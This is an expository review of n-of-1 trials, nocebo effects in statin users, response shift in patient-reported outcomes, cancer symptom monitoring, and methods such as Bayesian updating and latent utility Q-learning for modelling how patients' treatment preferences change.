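In the main PREEMPT trial, reported in *Effect of Mobile Device–Supported Single-Patient Multi-crossover Trials*, Kravitz, Schmid and colleagues randomly assigned 108 patients to set up an n-of-1 trial and 107 to usual care. After six months, pain interfered less with daily life in both groups. The n-of-1 group did better by 1.36 points on a scale from 41 to 78, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 2.91 points better to 0.19 worse). These patients rated shared decision-making about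 their medicines 11.9 points higher than the usual-care group did (2.6 to 21.2), and 88% said the app could help people like them. They did no better on pain intensity, overall health, taking their medicines as prescribed or satisfaction with care.

PREEMPT tested whether a formal schedule and daily ratings improve on usual care for chronic pain, and found at most a small gain. Patients in usual care also try treatments, since their doctors prescribe one, see how it goes and switch if necessary. The result therefore does not mean that trying treatments is useless.

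*Chronic pain treatment preferences change following participation in N-of-1 trials* (Kravitz, Marois and colleagues, 2021) covers the 87 patients who completed an N-of-1 trial and said which regimen they preferred before and after it. Of these, 35 (40%) changed their answer afterward. Eighteen had been unsure and formed a preference, eight had a preference and became unsure, and only nine switched from one regimen to the other.

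The study had no comparison group, and about 40% of the children in the Dutch hay fever trial also changed their favorite after taking only one treatment.

Whether an n-of-1 trial shows that one treatment is better for the patient depends on how "better" is defined. Kravitz and colleagues tried four definitions, two of which use a combined score that gives half the weight to pain and half to five side effects.

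| What counts as winning | Trials with a winner | Patients with a firm preference despite an unclear result | Patients who preferred the loser despite a clear result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly less pain | 24% | 82% | 29% |
| Even slightly better on pain and on at least three side effects | 63% | 78% | 20% |
| Better combined score, ignoring uncertainty | 51% | 74% | 25% |
| Better combined score, allowing for uncertainty | 33% | 79% | 31% |

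At least about three quarters of the patients with unclear results had a firm preference afterwards, whichever definition the researchers used. A patient in pain has to take something, so if two regimens relieve her pain about equally, she can still sensibly prefer the cheaper one or the one she is used to.

The results are more puzzling for patients whose trials had a clear winner. Under the strictest definition, which requires significantly less pain on one treatment than the other, 21 trials had a winner. In nine of these, the patient already preferred the winner, and eight of the nine patients kept that preference. In three, the patient had preferred the loser, and none of them switched. Of the nine patients who had been unsure, four chose the winner, three chose the loser and two stayed unsure. Altogether, 12 patients ended up preferring the winner and six the loser, a split that could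 easily arise by chance.

The loosest definition makes patients look more responsive. Of the 55 patients for whom one treatment did better, 36 preferred that treatment afterwards and 11 preferred the other. But 24 of the 36 had already preferred it before the trial began, so the trial may have reassured them without changing their preference.

### Whether these patients were mistaken

The three patients who kept a regimen that had clearly done worse on pain may have misunderstood their results. For *Patient Perceptions of Their Own Data in mHealth Technology–Enabled N-of-1 Trials*, Whitney, Ward and colleagues (2018) interviewed 33 PREEMPT patients just after they had reviewed their results. Of the 30 who said which graph had helped least, 16 named one of the two that showed statistical uncertainty. One patient compared such a graph to homework, and another said her clinician "had no idea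 what the graphs meant". The clinicians could take online training, but few seem to have done so.

A patient could also misjudge the regimens because she may remember one terrible afternoon on regimen B more vividly than two weeks of slightly milder pain. She may also have stayed with one regimen out of habit, since it was usually close to what she already took.

However, the strictest definition counts only pain. A patient whose pain was a point worse on regimen A might still prefer it because it didn't make her drowsy at work. Even the combined score gives the five side effects equal weight, which few patients would choose, and it leaves out cost, convenience, stomach trouble and worries about opioids. Kravitz and colleagues suggest that a composite score based on each patient's own priorities might have agreed more often with patients' final choices.

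Many of the patients had also lived with pain for years and had tried treatments on their own. Suppose that experience has convinced a patient that A relieves her pain by 2 points more than B, with a standard error of 0.5. Her n-of-1 trial then finds B better by 1 point, also with a standard error of 0.5. Taken alone, the trial gives B a 97.7% chance of being better, enough to win under the strictest definition. But her earlier estimate is just as precise, so the best estimate is the average of the two. That puts A ahead by half a point, and she would be right to stay with it.

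This works only if her past experience is that reliable. Barr and colleagues list what can mislead people who try treatments informally: pain fluctuates, placebos help, and patients tend to start something new when they feel worst, just before they would have improved anyway. N-of-1 trials are designed to correct these errors, so a patient who always trusts her past experience over the trial gains little from doing one.

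The interviews suggest that many patients learned more from the daily ratings than from the final comparison. "The most important factor for me was the diary," said one. Another noticed from the entries "how many days I'd been a space cadet". One patient invented a third regimen and took it for the last half of the trial because it worked better than either assigned regimen. The software would have counted those days toward A and B, so his preference was probably based on better information than his results were.

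There were only three patients and no record of why each kept her first choice, so nobody can tell which explanation is right. In practice, the clinician can ask the patient for her reasons and explain the graph if she misread it. If she says the regimen that did worse lets her sleep, the software should record how much sleep matters to her and not mark her choice as an error.

Patients sometimes follow their results closely. Brookes and colleagues ran nine n-of-1 trials for knee arthritis, each comparing either two painkillers or two knee supports. Six trials were completed. In three, one treatment worked better than the other, and all three patients continued with it. The other three patients found no benefit from either treatment and used neither regularly afterwards. The results came from daily diaries, which each patient discussed with a consultant. The numbers are very small, but these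 discussions may have helped patients act on their results.

### Whether n-of-1 trials improve health

In *A scoping review of randomized trials assessing the impact of n-of-1 trials*, Samuel, Wootton and colleagues (2022) looked for every randomized trial that compared n-of-1 trials with another way of choosing treatment. They found 12, eight of which had published results. The conditions included chronic pain, lung disease, an irregular heartbeat and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). One of the unfinished trials concerned statins, where the main question is whether the drug causes the side effects attributed to it.

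Only one of the 12 studies found a benefit on its main outcome. In that study, parents of children with ADHD were more willing to accept the drug methylphenidate if their child had been through an n-of-1 trial. But the researchers had not really assigned families at random. Pediatricians referred children to one of three clinics, only one of which used n-of-1 trials. Fewer than half of the families provided results at eight weeks. The main outcome also measured parents' acceptance of the drug rather than children's health.

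Several trials found gains on secondary outcomes. Some patients took less medication, which is a benefit if the n-of-1 trial showed that a drug wasn't helping them. Participants in the study of irregular heartbeat had fewer episodes, and parents in another ADHD trial were more satisfied with care. Researchers who measure many secondary outcomes will find some differences by chance, so these results are worth testing again but are weak evidence on their own.

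The lack of a clear benefit is not strong evidence against n-of-1 trials either. Most of the studies enrolled fewer than 70 people, and at most one reached its planned size. The largest recruited 446 people through the internet, but nearly 30% dropped out.

It is also possible that the n-of-1 method helps only some patients. It can't do much for someone who responds the same way to both treatments, or whose doctor would have found the better one within a few weeks. The patients with most to gain are those who respond very differently to the two treatments but whose symptoms vary so much that neither they nor their doctors can otherwise tell which works better.

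### Trying first or prescribing directly

TriMaster did not test whether trying several drugs leaves people better off than prescribing one and changing it if necessary. Shields and colleagues say a trial comparing these approaches should come next, and nobody seems to have done one for diabetes drugs. People who choose after trying several drugs might stay on their choice for longer, but they also spend up to eight months on drugs they end up rejecting. A patient who does well on the first prescription avoids those extra months.

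The nearest comparison is spinal cord stimulation, which sends electrical pulses through a wire near the spine to relieve nerve pain. According to *Screening trials of spinal cord stimulation for neuropathic pain in England*, surgeons usually connect the wire to an external stimulator first and implant the full device only if it helps. In *Does a screening trial for spinal cord stimulation*, Eldabe, Duarte and colleagues (2020) tested whether this first step is worthwhile by randomly assigning patients to have it or to go straight to the implant.

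Trying a spinal cord stimulator before committing to it did not seem to improve pain relief. In the three-year follow-up, *Does a Screening Trial for Spinal Cord Stimulation*, 33% of patients who tried the device first had good pain relief, compared with 31% of those who did not. Average pain differed by 0.60 points, which could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.83 to 0.63), and the groups were equally likely to have the device removed. Only 66 patients completed the follow-up, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

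This result suggests that trying a treatment first may not help, but it applies only loosely to drugs. The patients were deciding whether to have one treatment rather than choosing among several. The test also required its own operation, whereas a patient can try a tablet and stop taking it.

### Treatments that patients cannot usefully try

Patients can't try an irreversible treatment, such as a joint replacement, before choosing it. Trying treatments first also works badly when a disease is changing quickly, because a patient who gets worse during her second treatment can't tell whether the drug or the disease is responsible. This may explain part of the order effect in PISCES, where some patients' cancer progressed before they could switch.

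Some harms are too rare or too slow to show up while a patient is trying a drug. Canagliflozin occasionally causes diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acids in the blood. If a harm affects one patient in 1,000 during a four-month course, the other 999 will finish the course with no sign of the risk. Shields and colleagues recommend that doctors discuss such harms when the patient makes her final choice.

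Patients cannot feel some of a drug's benefits. Drugs like canagliflozin protect the heart and kidneys of people at high risk, and evidence for this grew after TriMaster began. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Patients should pick their own diabetes therapy, suggest UK researchers*, diabetes pharmacist Philip Newland-Jones objects that doctors now choose these drugs for reasons beyond glucose, weight and side effects. About 19% of TriMaster participants had heart or kidney problems that would now favor a drug like canagliflozin. For them, feeling slightly better on sitagliptin might be a poor reason to choose it. The rest could still reasonably go by how they felt.

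Trying treatments before choosing one also takes time and money. In one small arthritis trial that Samuel and colleagues reviewed, the n-of-1 group needed extra visits, and the researchers counted those costs against it. Apps reduce the number of visits, but someone still has to set up the comparison and discuss the results. Shields and colleagues argue that trying diabetes drugs in turn would fit into the reviews that patients already have every three or four months. Some patients will not want to try anything new. Brookes and colleagues invited ten people to compare painkillers, and six declined, including a woman who looked after her sick husband and couldn't risk side effects.

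Samuel and colleagues list depression among the conditions that might suit n-of-1 trials. This seems optimistic for a patient starting an antidepressant. If each period lasted six to eight weeks, taking two drugs twice each would require 24 to 32 weeks. If she recovered on the first drug, the second would have no depression to relieve, and few doctors would switch her just to complete the comparison. Designs that change the schedule as results come in could shorten the trial, but the drugs would still need weeks to work.

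She can learn about some side effects much sooner. Nausea usually starts within days, so in two weeks she could learn a good deal about whether a drug nauseates her, but not whether the nausea would last or whether the drug would lift her mood. If she tried two drugs for two weeks each, she could rule out one that made her very sick. If she tolerated both, she would still have to choose without knowing which worked better for her.

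## Telling a drug's side effects from other causes

A patient who feels sick during her first two weeks on an antidepressant will probably blame the drug. She may be right, but she could have caught a stomach bug, or felt sick for months without paying much attention to it. Software that learns from her reports could lower its estimate of how well she tolerates the drug in all of these cases.

Howard, Wood and Francis (2022), in *Why Do I Get Side Effects?*, describe four possible causes of symptoms that people blame on a drug. One is the nocebo effect, in which taking a treatment and expecting harm brings on real symptoms that its active ingredient does not cause. The causes predict different things about what happens next:

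| Cause | If she stops the tablets | If she takes a different drug |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms she had all along | They continue | They continue |
| A passing illness | It clears up, as it would have anyway | It clears up |
| The nocebo effect | The symptoms ease | They may return if she expects harm from that drug too |
| The drug itself | The symptoms ease | They may return if the two drugs act in similar ways |

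She would feel better after stopping in three of the four cases, so relief is weak evidence about the cause. Restarting the drug is not a much better test. People tend to stop a drug when they feel worst and restart it when they feel well, so a symptom that comes and goes by itself will seem to depend on the drug.

### SAMSON: statin, placebo and empty bottles

Statins lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks and strokes, but many people stop taking them because of muscle pain or tiredness. *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) reports on SAMSON, a set of n-of-1 trials in 60 such people in the UK. All had developed intolerable symptoms within two weeks of starting a statin and did not intend to take one again.

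Each participant received 12 bottles, one per month, in random order. Four contained atorvastatin, four identical placebo tablets, and four were empty. Participants rated their symptoms every day on a phone app, from 0 for none to 100 for the worst imaginable. If they found a month's tablets intolerable, they could stop taking them and wait for the next bottle.

| | Statin | Placebo | No tablets |
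|---|---|---|---|
| Mean symptom score (95% confidence interval) | 16.3 (13.0 to 19.6) | 15.4 (12.1 to 18.7) | 8.0 (4.7 to 11.3) |
| Months of tablets stopped early | 46 of 213 (22%) | 38 of 221 (17%) | n/a |

Participants felt about twice as bad on statins as on no tablets, so they had been right that statin tablets made them feel worse. But they felt almost as bad on placebo. The nocebo ratio expresses this as the share of the extra symptoms on statins that also appeared on placebo:

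(15.4 − 8.0) / (16.3 − 8.0) = 7.4 / 8.3, or about 0.9

The researchers could not have made this calculation without the empty bottles, because they could not have told whether the placebo tablets caused symptoms or participants would have had them anyway.

Howard and colleagues had planned to calculate a ratio for each participant and average the results, but some people felt no worse, or felt better, on statins than with no tablets. Someone who scores 10 with no tablets, 14 on placebo and 10.5 on statins has a ratio of 4 / 0.5, or 8. If her statin score were 9.5, the ratio would be −8. The average of the individual ratios was 2.2, with a 95% confidence interval from −62.3 to 66.7, too wide to be useful. On the advice of an independent statistician, the researchers pooled everyone's scores before calculating the ratio. Changing the main measure after the results come in is usually a reason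 for suspicion, but the three mean scores support the same conclusion without any ratio.

The 0.9 ratio is imprecise. Statin and placebo scores did not differ significantly (P = 0.39), but a rough calculation from that P value is consistent with a true drug effect of up to about 3 points, which would account for about a third of the extra symptoms. The ratio also describes the group as a whole, and a few participants may have reacted to the drug itself.

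Doctors often judge whether a drug is responsible for symptoms by how they start and stop. In SAMSON, neither how strongly symptoms came on nor how much they eased after stopping helped tell statin from placebo. Within three days of stopping, symptom scores fell by more than half on 50% of occasions with the statin and 60% with placebo.

Six months after the trial, 30 of the 60 participants were back on statins, including ten who had stopped taking a month's tablets early because of intolerable symptoms. This is encouraging for people who had given up on the drugs, but the trial had no comparison group, so some might have restarted without the trial, after a good conversation with a doctor or after trying again. The results also apply only to symptoms that start within two weeks and to one statin at one dose.

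### StatinWISE

*Statin treatment and muscle symptoms* (Herrett, Williamson and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger series of n-of-1 trials, StatinWISE, with 200 patients from general practices. Three quarters had stopped taking statins because of muscle symptoms, and the rest were thinking of stopping. Each patient was given atorvastatin for three two-month periods and placebo for three, and rated their muscle symptoms from 0 to 10 in the last week of each period.

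Among the 151 people with ratings on both the statin and the placebo, scores averaged 0.11 points lower on the statin, a difference that chance could easily explain (95% confidence interval −0.36 to 0.14). Intolerable muscle symptoms led 18 people to withdraw during a statin period and 13 during a placebo period. StatinWISE had no periods without tablets, so it cannot separate the nocebo effect from aches people would have had anyway. But its results make it less likely that SAMSON's findings arose only because its 60 volunteers were unusual.

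Eighty-six of the 200 did not finish, which is a weakness. Of the 113 who finished and discussed their results, 74 had restarted statins or intended to. This measure is less demanding than SAMSON's, which counted people actually taking them.

The researchers told 17 of these patients that the statin might be contributing to their symptoms, because their scores were at least one point higher when they took it. Chance alone would give some people a one-point difference, so not all 17 necessarily reacted to the drug. Nine of the 17 still planned to take statins. Among the 96 whose results suggested the statin was not the cause, 65 planned to take it and 31 did not. The cause of a symptom matters to patients, but it does not alone determine whether they plan to take the drug.

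### Whether the cause should matter

Nocebo symptoms are real. Howard, Wood and Francis compare them to the sweating and palpitations of someone threatened by an armed robber. A patient who aches whenever she takes a statin has a good reason to refuse it, whatever causes the aches. Most SAMSON participants had been prescribed statins to prevent a first heart attack or stroke, so they would have felt no benefit to make up for the pain. After the trial, 18 people still declined statins because of side effects, and their results don't make that unreasonable.

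A doctor who writes "statin intolerant" in a patient's record is also predicting that the patient won't tolerate statins in the future. That prediction would have been wrong for the ten people who stopped tablets early in SAMSON and later went back to statins. Software that relied on it might never have offered them a statin again.

Both positions fit the utility formula. Tolerability should include everything the patient feels on the tablets when the decision is about today, because nocebo pain hurts as much as any other pain. But the cause matters a great deal when predicting how the patient will feel next year, on another dose or on a related drug.

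Applying SAMSON's 0.9 to antidepressants would be a mistake. Alarming media reports may have taught people to expect harm from statins in particular, and in blinded trials many antidepressants cause more nausea and sexual problems than placebo does. Stopping an antidepressant suddenly can also cause nausea and dizziness, which makes the informal test of stopping and restarting even harder to interpret.

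### When the same score means something else

A patient may rate her nausea 7 out of 10 in the first week of treatment. She then has a bad bout of food poisoning, and a month later she rates the same level of nausea as a 4. Software would record an improvement, but only her idea of what counts as severe has changed.

Researchers call this response shift, a change in the meaning of a person's answers about her own health. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) describes three forms. The nausea example is recalibration, a change in the patient's internal standard, which can make a drug's tolerability seem to change when it hasn't. In reprioritization, she gives different weight to parts of her life, such as work and sleep, when she judges her overall health. This is close to a change in what matters to her. In reconceptualization, "health"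 comes to mean something different to her.

The most common test for response shift, a change in the standard a patient uses to rate her symptoms, is the then-test. A patient might rate her fatigue 6 before treatment and 6 again after three months. At three months, the researcher also asks her to re-rate her fatigue before treatment, and she says 4. By her present standard, her fatigue has risen from 4 to 6, and the drop from 6 to 4 in her rating of the earlier fatigue is the response shift. But she may have given the lower rating because she has forgotten how tired she was, or because she assumes that treatment must have made her more tired.

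Structural equation models don't rely on patients' memory. Researchers ask several questions about the same thing, such as worst pain and usual pain, and check whether the answers keep the same relationship over time. If ratings of worst pain fall while the others stay level, patients may have changed their standard for bad pain, or they may have started a painkiller that works only on the worst episodes. Sébille and colleagues use the painkiller example to show why a statistical signal is not enough to establish that patients' standards changed.

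Another approach is to have patients rate the same written description of an illness or treatment more than once, as Jansen and colleagues did in their radiotherapy study. Any change in the rating must then come from the patient, whose standards or priorities may have changed or whose attention may have lapsed.

Sébille and colleagues examined 11 methods for detecting response shift and found no single best one. Most work only for groups and assume that the majority of people shift in the same direction. Results also depend heavily on the method. Sawatzky, Verdam and colleagues (2024), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, combined 171 studies and estimated that a single check finds response shift 20% of the time on average, with rates of 14% for structural equation models and similar methods, 30% for the then-test and 50% for methods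 based on regression. The average effect was fairly small, at 0.30 standard deviations. Even that may be too high, because the researchers ignored the sign of each effect, so random errors could not cancel out.

*Impact of response shift on change in patient-reported outcomes* (Verdam, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examined whether correcting for response shift changes a study's conclusions. The correction changed the size or statistical significance of a result, or a decision based on it, in 61 of the 89 studies with enough information (69%). The figure was 79% for the then-test, which relies on patients' recall, but only 29% for structural equation models, so some of the apparent impact may come from faulty memory. A decision, such as whether a treatment works or is worth its cost, changed in only seven studies, but that count could be too low because few researchers looked at decisions.

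These tests can show that a group's scores may have drifted, but not whether one patient's 4 means what her 7 meant a month ago. A more practical safeguard is to supplement ratings with questions about events, such as how many times she vomited or whether she missed work, because the answers depend less on her idea of "severe".

### What symptom questionnaires record

Cancer researchers have developed questionnaires about side effects. In the National Cancer Institute's *NCI- PRO-CTCAE® ITEMS-ENGLISH (UNIVERSAL)* (2023), patients rate, for example, how severe their dry mouth was at its worst in the past seven days, from "none" to "very severe". The full set has 124 questions on 78 symptoms, which cover, depending on the symptom, how often it occurs, how severe it is, how much it interferes with daily life, how much of it there is or simply whether it is present.

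GP5, a question from another questionnaire, covers side effects as a whole. Patients rate the statement "I am bothered by side effects of treatment" from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very much").

| What the patient reports | What it mainly reflects |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Tolerance, if the drug is the cause |
| Severity | Tolerance, if the drug is the cause, and her standard for "severe" |
| Interference | Tolerance and her circumstances |
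| Overall bother | Tolerance and priorities together |

A slight tremor may hardly interfere with a teacher's work but make a surgeon's impossible. How much a side effect bothers a patient depends even more on the person, since two patients who vomit equally often can mind it very differently. But the degree of bother does not directly measure a patient's priorities, because it does not show how much benefit the patient would give up to be rid of the side effect.

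*How do patients interpret and respond to a single-item global indicator* (Peipert, Shaunfield and colleagues, 2022) cites a definition of tolerability used in cancer research, based on how far side effects change a patient's "ability or desire" to keep to treatment. This definition combines two different problems. A patient may be unable to continue because she can't keep the tablets down, or able to continue but no longer think it worthwhile. Software that updates its estimates needs data that distinguish between the two.

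In the same paper, nearly all of the patients interviewed during treatment found the GP5 question clear and relevant. Of 16 people who had not yet had drug treatment or radiotherapy, 40% found it irrelevant, and people in this group most often answered by thinking about the side effects they expected. This may help explain why about a third of women in two breast cancer trials reported at least a little bother at the start. Some may also have been thinking of surgery or earlier treatment. A tool needs an answer from before the first tablet so that it doesn't count earlier complaints as side effects of the drug.

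Once treatment is under way, knowing how much side effects bother patients helps to identify those who may stop. Peipert, Ganatra and colleagues (2025), in *Overall side‐effect bother consistently associated with early treatment discontinuation*, analyzed four cancer trials. Patients who were severely bothered at three months had 2.8 to 6.8 times the odds of stopping early because of side effects. But only 4% to 5% of women in the two breast cancer trials stopped for that reason, so most of those who were severely bothered probably stayed on treatment. They may have put up with the side effects because avoiding a return of the cancer mattered more to them.

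### Symptom monitoring during cancer treatment

Recent trials have tested whether patients benefit when clinics regularly collect symptom reports and respond to them. In PRO-TECT, a US trial at 52 cancer practices, patients at half of the practices were invited to complete weekly surveys, and bad or worsening symptoms triggered an alert to the care team. *Symptom monitoring with electronic patient-reported outcomes during cancer treatment* (Basch, Schrag and colleagues, 2025) reports no difference in survival among 1,191 people with metastatic cancer. Monitored patients averaged 1.02 emergency visits in a year, compared with 1.30 under usual care, and their physical function declined later (after a median of 12.6 months, compared with 8.5). The fall in emergency visits is especially convincing because a change in how patients use a rating scale could not easily produce it. Patients completed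 91.5% of the weekly surveys, so frequent questions are feasible, at least for people with a serious illness.

Two German trials from 2026 had more mixed results. Karsten, Gebert and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic Patient-Reported Outcome Monitoring With Alert-Based Interventions in Metastatic Breast Cancer*, followed 909 women. After six months, fatigue was 5.4 points lower with weekly reports and alerts than with usual care, which exceeds the 3.3-point difference that is enough to matter to patients. However, the women gave their starting scores after learning which group they were in, and the monitored group already reported less fatigue. The researchers adjusted for this but could not rule out that knowing the group, or answering more than 50 questions every week, changed how women rated themselves.

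In *Real-Time Electronic Patient-Reported Outcome Monitoring With Digital Triage and Care-Team Integration*, Deutsch, Volmer and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in early breast cancer by giving both groups a support app and only one group weekly checks and alerts as well. That group had 3.9 points less fatigue at the end of treatment and small improvements in anxiety and social life, but all the differences were below the five points the researchers considered important.

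None of these trials tested whether the drug had caused a symptom. An alert about fatigue could be due to chemotherapy, the cancer or a difficult week at home, and the care team had to work out which. In the trial by Karsten and colleagues, staff contacted patients about 2,559 alerts, and almost half of those alerts needed no action. That rate is acceptable when an alert only leads to a phone call, but software that lowered its rating of a drug after every alert would soon rule out most drugs.

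### What to store about a bad reaction

A useful record keeps the symptom, its likely cause and the patient's opinion of it apart. An entry for a hypothetical drug A might look like this:

| What to store | Example |
|---|---|
| Symptom | Moderate nausea most mornings from day 3; late for work twice |
| Before treatment | Nausea about once a month |
| Treatment at the time | Drug A at the starting dose; no other medicines |
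| Likely cause | 60% chance that it was the drug (plausible range 40% to 80%) |
| Bother | "Quite a bit" |
| Her decision | Stopped on day 21; might try a lower dose |

The 60% can come from placebo-controlled trials. If 25% of people on drug A report nausea and 10% on placebo do, the drug accounts for about 15 of every 25 cases, or 60%. This is only a starting point because it describes an average patient and assumes that the drug's effect adds to the other causes. The estimate should fall if she had felt sick every morning before treatment, and rise if the nausea returned on the drug but not on placebo in a blinded comparison. Patients can rarely get matching placebo tablets, although Herrett and colleagues suggest that clinics could offer them in ready-made trial packs.

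The estimate can change which drug she takes next. In the earlier example with three drugs and a weight of 0.7 on benefit, drug B had a utility of 0.63. Drug C, from the same class as A, had a benefit of 0.78 and an expected tolerability of 0.40. If A made her sick, C probably would too, so its tolerability would be 0.10 and its utility 0.58, which is lower than B's. If something else made her sick, C's tolerability stays at 0.40 and its utility is 0.67, which is higher than B's.

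| Chance that drug A caused the nausea | Expected tolerability of C | Utility of C | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.657 | C |
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.612 | B |

The two drugs tie at 40%, the bottom of the plausible range in her record, so B is only slightly better. If the cause was a nocebo effect that would recur with any antidepressant, it would make both B and C less tolerable without changing their ranking.

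Her answer that the nausea bothers her "quite a bit" should not by itself change the weight of 0.7, since moderate nausea every morning would bother most people. If she had reported mild nausea that bothered her "very much", the doctor would have more reason to ask how much relief she would give up to avoid it. She can also decline C regardless of the calculation. The doctor should then record that she declined it and why, not that she cannot tolerate it.

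## Estimating preferences that are still forming

Even a good record of why a patient stopped a drug may fit more than one explanation. Software can keep several explanations, give each a probability, and adjust the probabilities as the patient reports more.

### One question and two explanations

The patient choosing between three drugs had w = 0.7 and stopped A after three weeks. If her body tolerated A worse than expected, C suits her better than B (0.666 to 0.630). If her priorities changed and w fell to 0.45, B suits her better (0.655 to 0.571). Suppose her doctor gives the first explanation a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4. The expected utility of each drug is its average utility, weighted by those probabilities:

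B: 0.6 × 0.630 + 0.4 × 0.655 = 0.640

C: 0.6 × 0.666 + 0.4 × 0.571 = 0.628

B has the higher expected value, even though C is the better drug under the more likely explanation, because she would lose 0.084 if C were the wrong choice but only 0.036 if B were.

The doctor can also ask the patient whether the side effects were worse than she expected. Suppose she would say yes with probability 0.9 if her tolerance was the problem and 0.3 if her priorities changed. The 0.3 allows for a patient who had the side effects her doctor described but found them harder to live with than she had imagined. Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's probability by the chance of the answer she gave, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the tolerance explanation started at 0.6 and the priorities explanation at 0.4, a yes raises the tolerance explanation to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12), or 0.82.

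| Her answer | Chance of this answer | Probability that tolerance was the problem | Expected utility of B | Expected utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| No | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.651 | 0.588 |

A yes favors C and a no favors B. Averaged over both answers, asking first raises her expected utility from 0.640 to 0.649 (using unrounded figures). Knowing for certain which explanation was right would raise it to 0.662, so one question provides a little under half of the possible gain. The gain is small, but the question takes seconds, and she could lose six to eight weeks to a wrong choice.

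A question is useful only if some answer to it would change the prescription. Here C is a better choice than B when the probability of the tolerance explanation is above 0.7. If the doctor had started at 0.95, a "no" would have lowered it only to 0.73, so C would have been the better choice whatever the answer.

The software uses later reports in the same way. After a yes, the doctor might ask whether she would have stayed on A if the side effects had been as described. Suppose the chance of a yes is 0.8 if tolerance was the problem and 0.3 if her priorities changed. A second yes raises the probability of the tolerance explanation from 0.82 to 0.92. A no lowers it to 0.56, which makes B the better choice again. This calculation treats the two answers as separate pieces of evidence, so if she gave both on a bad morning, the software would count that morning's effect twice.

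The result also assumes that C is unrelated to A. If C's tolerability would fall to 0.30 under the first explanation, B is the better choice whatever she answers, so the question is no longer worth asking for this decision. There may also be another explanation, such as worsening depression or a stomach bug. Software that considers only two explanations can assign a very high probability to one of them when both are wrong.

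A fuller model would give a probability to every combination of w and tolerability, which would allow many more possible questions. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing among them. Clinicians compare two sets of outcomes, such as less tremor with hallucinations and more tremor without them, and say which is better. The method selects the comparison that most reduces uncertainty about which treatment is preferable, whereas most earlier methods select the one that reveals most about preferences in general. On partly simulated data about Parkinson's disease, with 13 outcomes, it led to better treatment choices than existing methods for the same number of questions. However, it estimates the views of an average clinician, so developers would have to put the questions to an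 individual patient to use it for her priorities.

### Utilities on a shared scale

Calculating the expected utility of B involves adding 0.630 (using w = 0.7) to 0.655 (using w = 0.45). This assumes that a point of utility means the same under her old priorities as under her new ones. The formula builds in this assumption by always scoring full relief without side effects as 1 and no relief with unbearable side effects as 0.

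Her choices cannot confirm this assumption. If every utility under the changed priorities were halved, B would still beat C under those priorities, and she would make all the same choices. But the expected utilities would become 0.509 for B and 0.514 for C, so the recommendation would switch to C.

The usual scale is a reasonable default, since both sets of priorities belong to one person facing the same best and worst outcomes. Developers could still check whether the recommendation changes under a different scale. They could also avoid the comparison by recommending the drug most likely to be best, here C with a probability of 0.6. That rule needs only a ranking of the drugs under each explanation, but it ignores how much she loses if the ranking is wrong.

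### Latent utility Q-learning

Statisticians have extended this calculation to sequences of treatments. A dynamic treatment regime is a set of rules for choosing each treatment based on the patient's history so far. One rule might be to start with drug B and switch to C if symptoms have not halved by week 8. Most methods for finding good rules optimize a single outcome chosen in advance, as if all patients wanted the same thing.

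Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, replace that single outcome with a weighted sum. With three outcomes, a patient's utility is

U = E₁Y₁ + E₂Y₂ + E₃Y₃

The Ys are her outcomes at the end of treatment, and the Es are her priorities, which add up to one. The Es are latent (not directly observed), so the software infers them from what she reports between treatments.

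The simulations are based on BEST, a US trial in chronic low back pain with a planned size of at least 600 people. Patients are randomly assigned to one of four treatments. Depending on how they respond, they then continue it, add another or switch, and any new treatment is also assigned at random. Before the first treatment, they answer 12 questions that each offer a choice between two scenarios, and they rank three outcomes. After it, they repeat both tasks and rate their satisfaction from 1 to 7. They rate their satisfaction again at the end.

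The method first estimates how answers depend on priorities. A patient who cares most about pain should usually choose the scenario with less pain, and should be more satisfied when her pain improves than when her activity does. The software then uses her answers to work out a range of plausible priorities and takes the average. Separately, it uses data from all patients to predict each outcome under each treatment. Multiplying the average priorities by the predicted outcomes gives each treatment's expected utility.

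Suppose her average priorities are 0.5 for pain, 0.2 for enjoyment of life and 0.3 for activity. One treatment should bring her to 7, 5 and 4 on scales from 0 to 10, where higher is better, and another to 5, 6 and 7. Weighted by her priorities, the first scores 5.7 and the second 5.8, so the software recommends the second. Q-learning, the standard method that this one extends, starts from the last decision and works backwards, because the value of a first treatment depends on what the doctor can do afterwards.

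Priorities and outcomes can be estimated separately only if the patient's reports capture every way her priorities affect her treatment and health. The reports could easily miss something. For example, a patient who hates feeling drowsy may skip tablets without telling anyone. Because the questionnaires don't record the skipped tablets, the software underestimates how well the drug works.

Zitovsky and colleagues compared the method with three alternatives in 400 simulated trials of each size. The figures are gains in utility, on a scale from 0 to 10, over the treatments that the simulated patients had received:

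| How the rules were chosen | 600 patients | 4,800 patients |
|---|---|---|
| True priorities known | 0.190 | 0.303 |
| Latent utility Q-learning | 0.177 | 0.288 |
| Simple average of the outcomes | 0.171 | 0.277 |
| Final satisfaction rating | 0.116 | 0.341 |

With 600 patients, inferring priorities beat ignoring them by 0.006 points out of 10, a difference no patient would notice. Perfect knowledge of priorities added only 0.019 points. With 4,800 patients, aiming for a high final satisfaction rating did best, although the paper describes known priorities as giving the largest gains. In a second simulation with eight treatment decisions and 600 patients, the advantage over the simple average grew to 0.046 points.

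These small gains depend on how far the simulated treatments differ and how strongly the outcomes conflict, both of which the researchers chose, so they do not mean that priorities matter little in real care. But they are a reason to find out how much knowing priorities could improve a tool before building complex software to infer them.

Assuming the wrong distribution of priorities across patients caused more error than using a small sample. When the researchers assumed the correct distribution, the average error in the estimates fell from 0.18 with 300 patients to 0.05 with 4,800, but when they assumed the wrong one, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.63.

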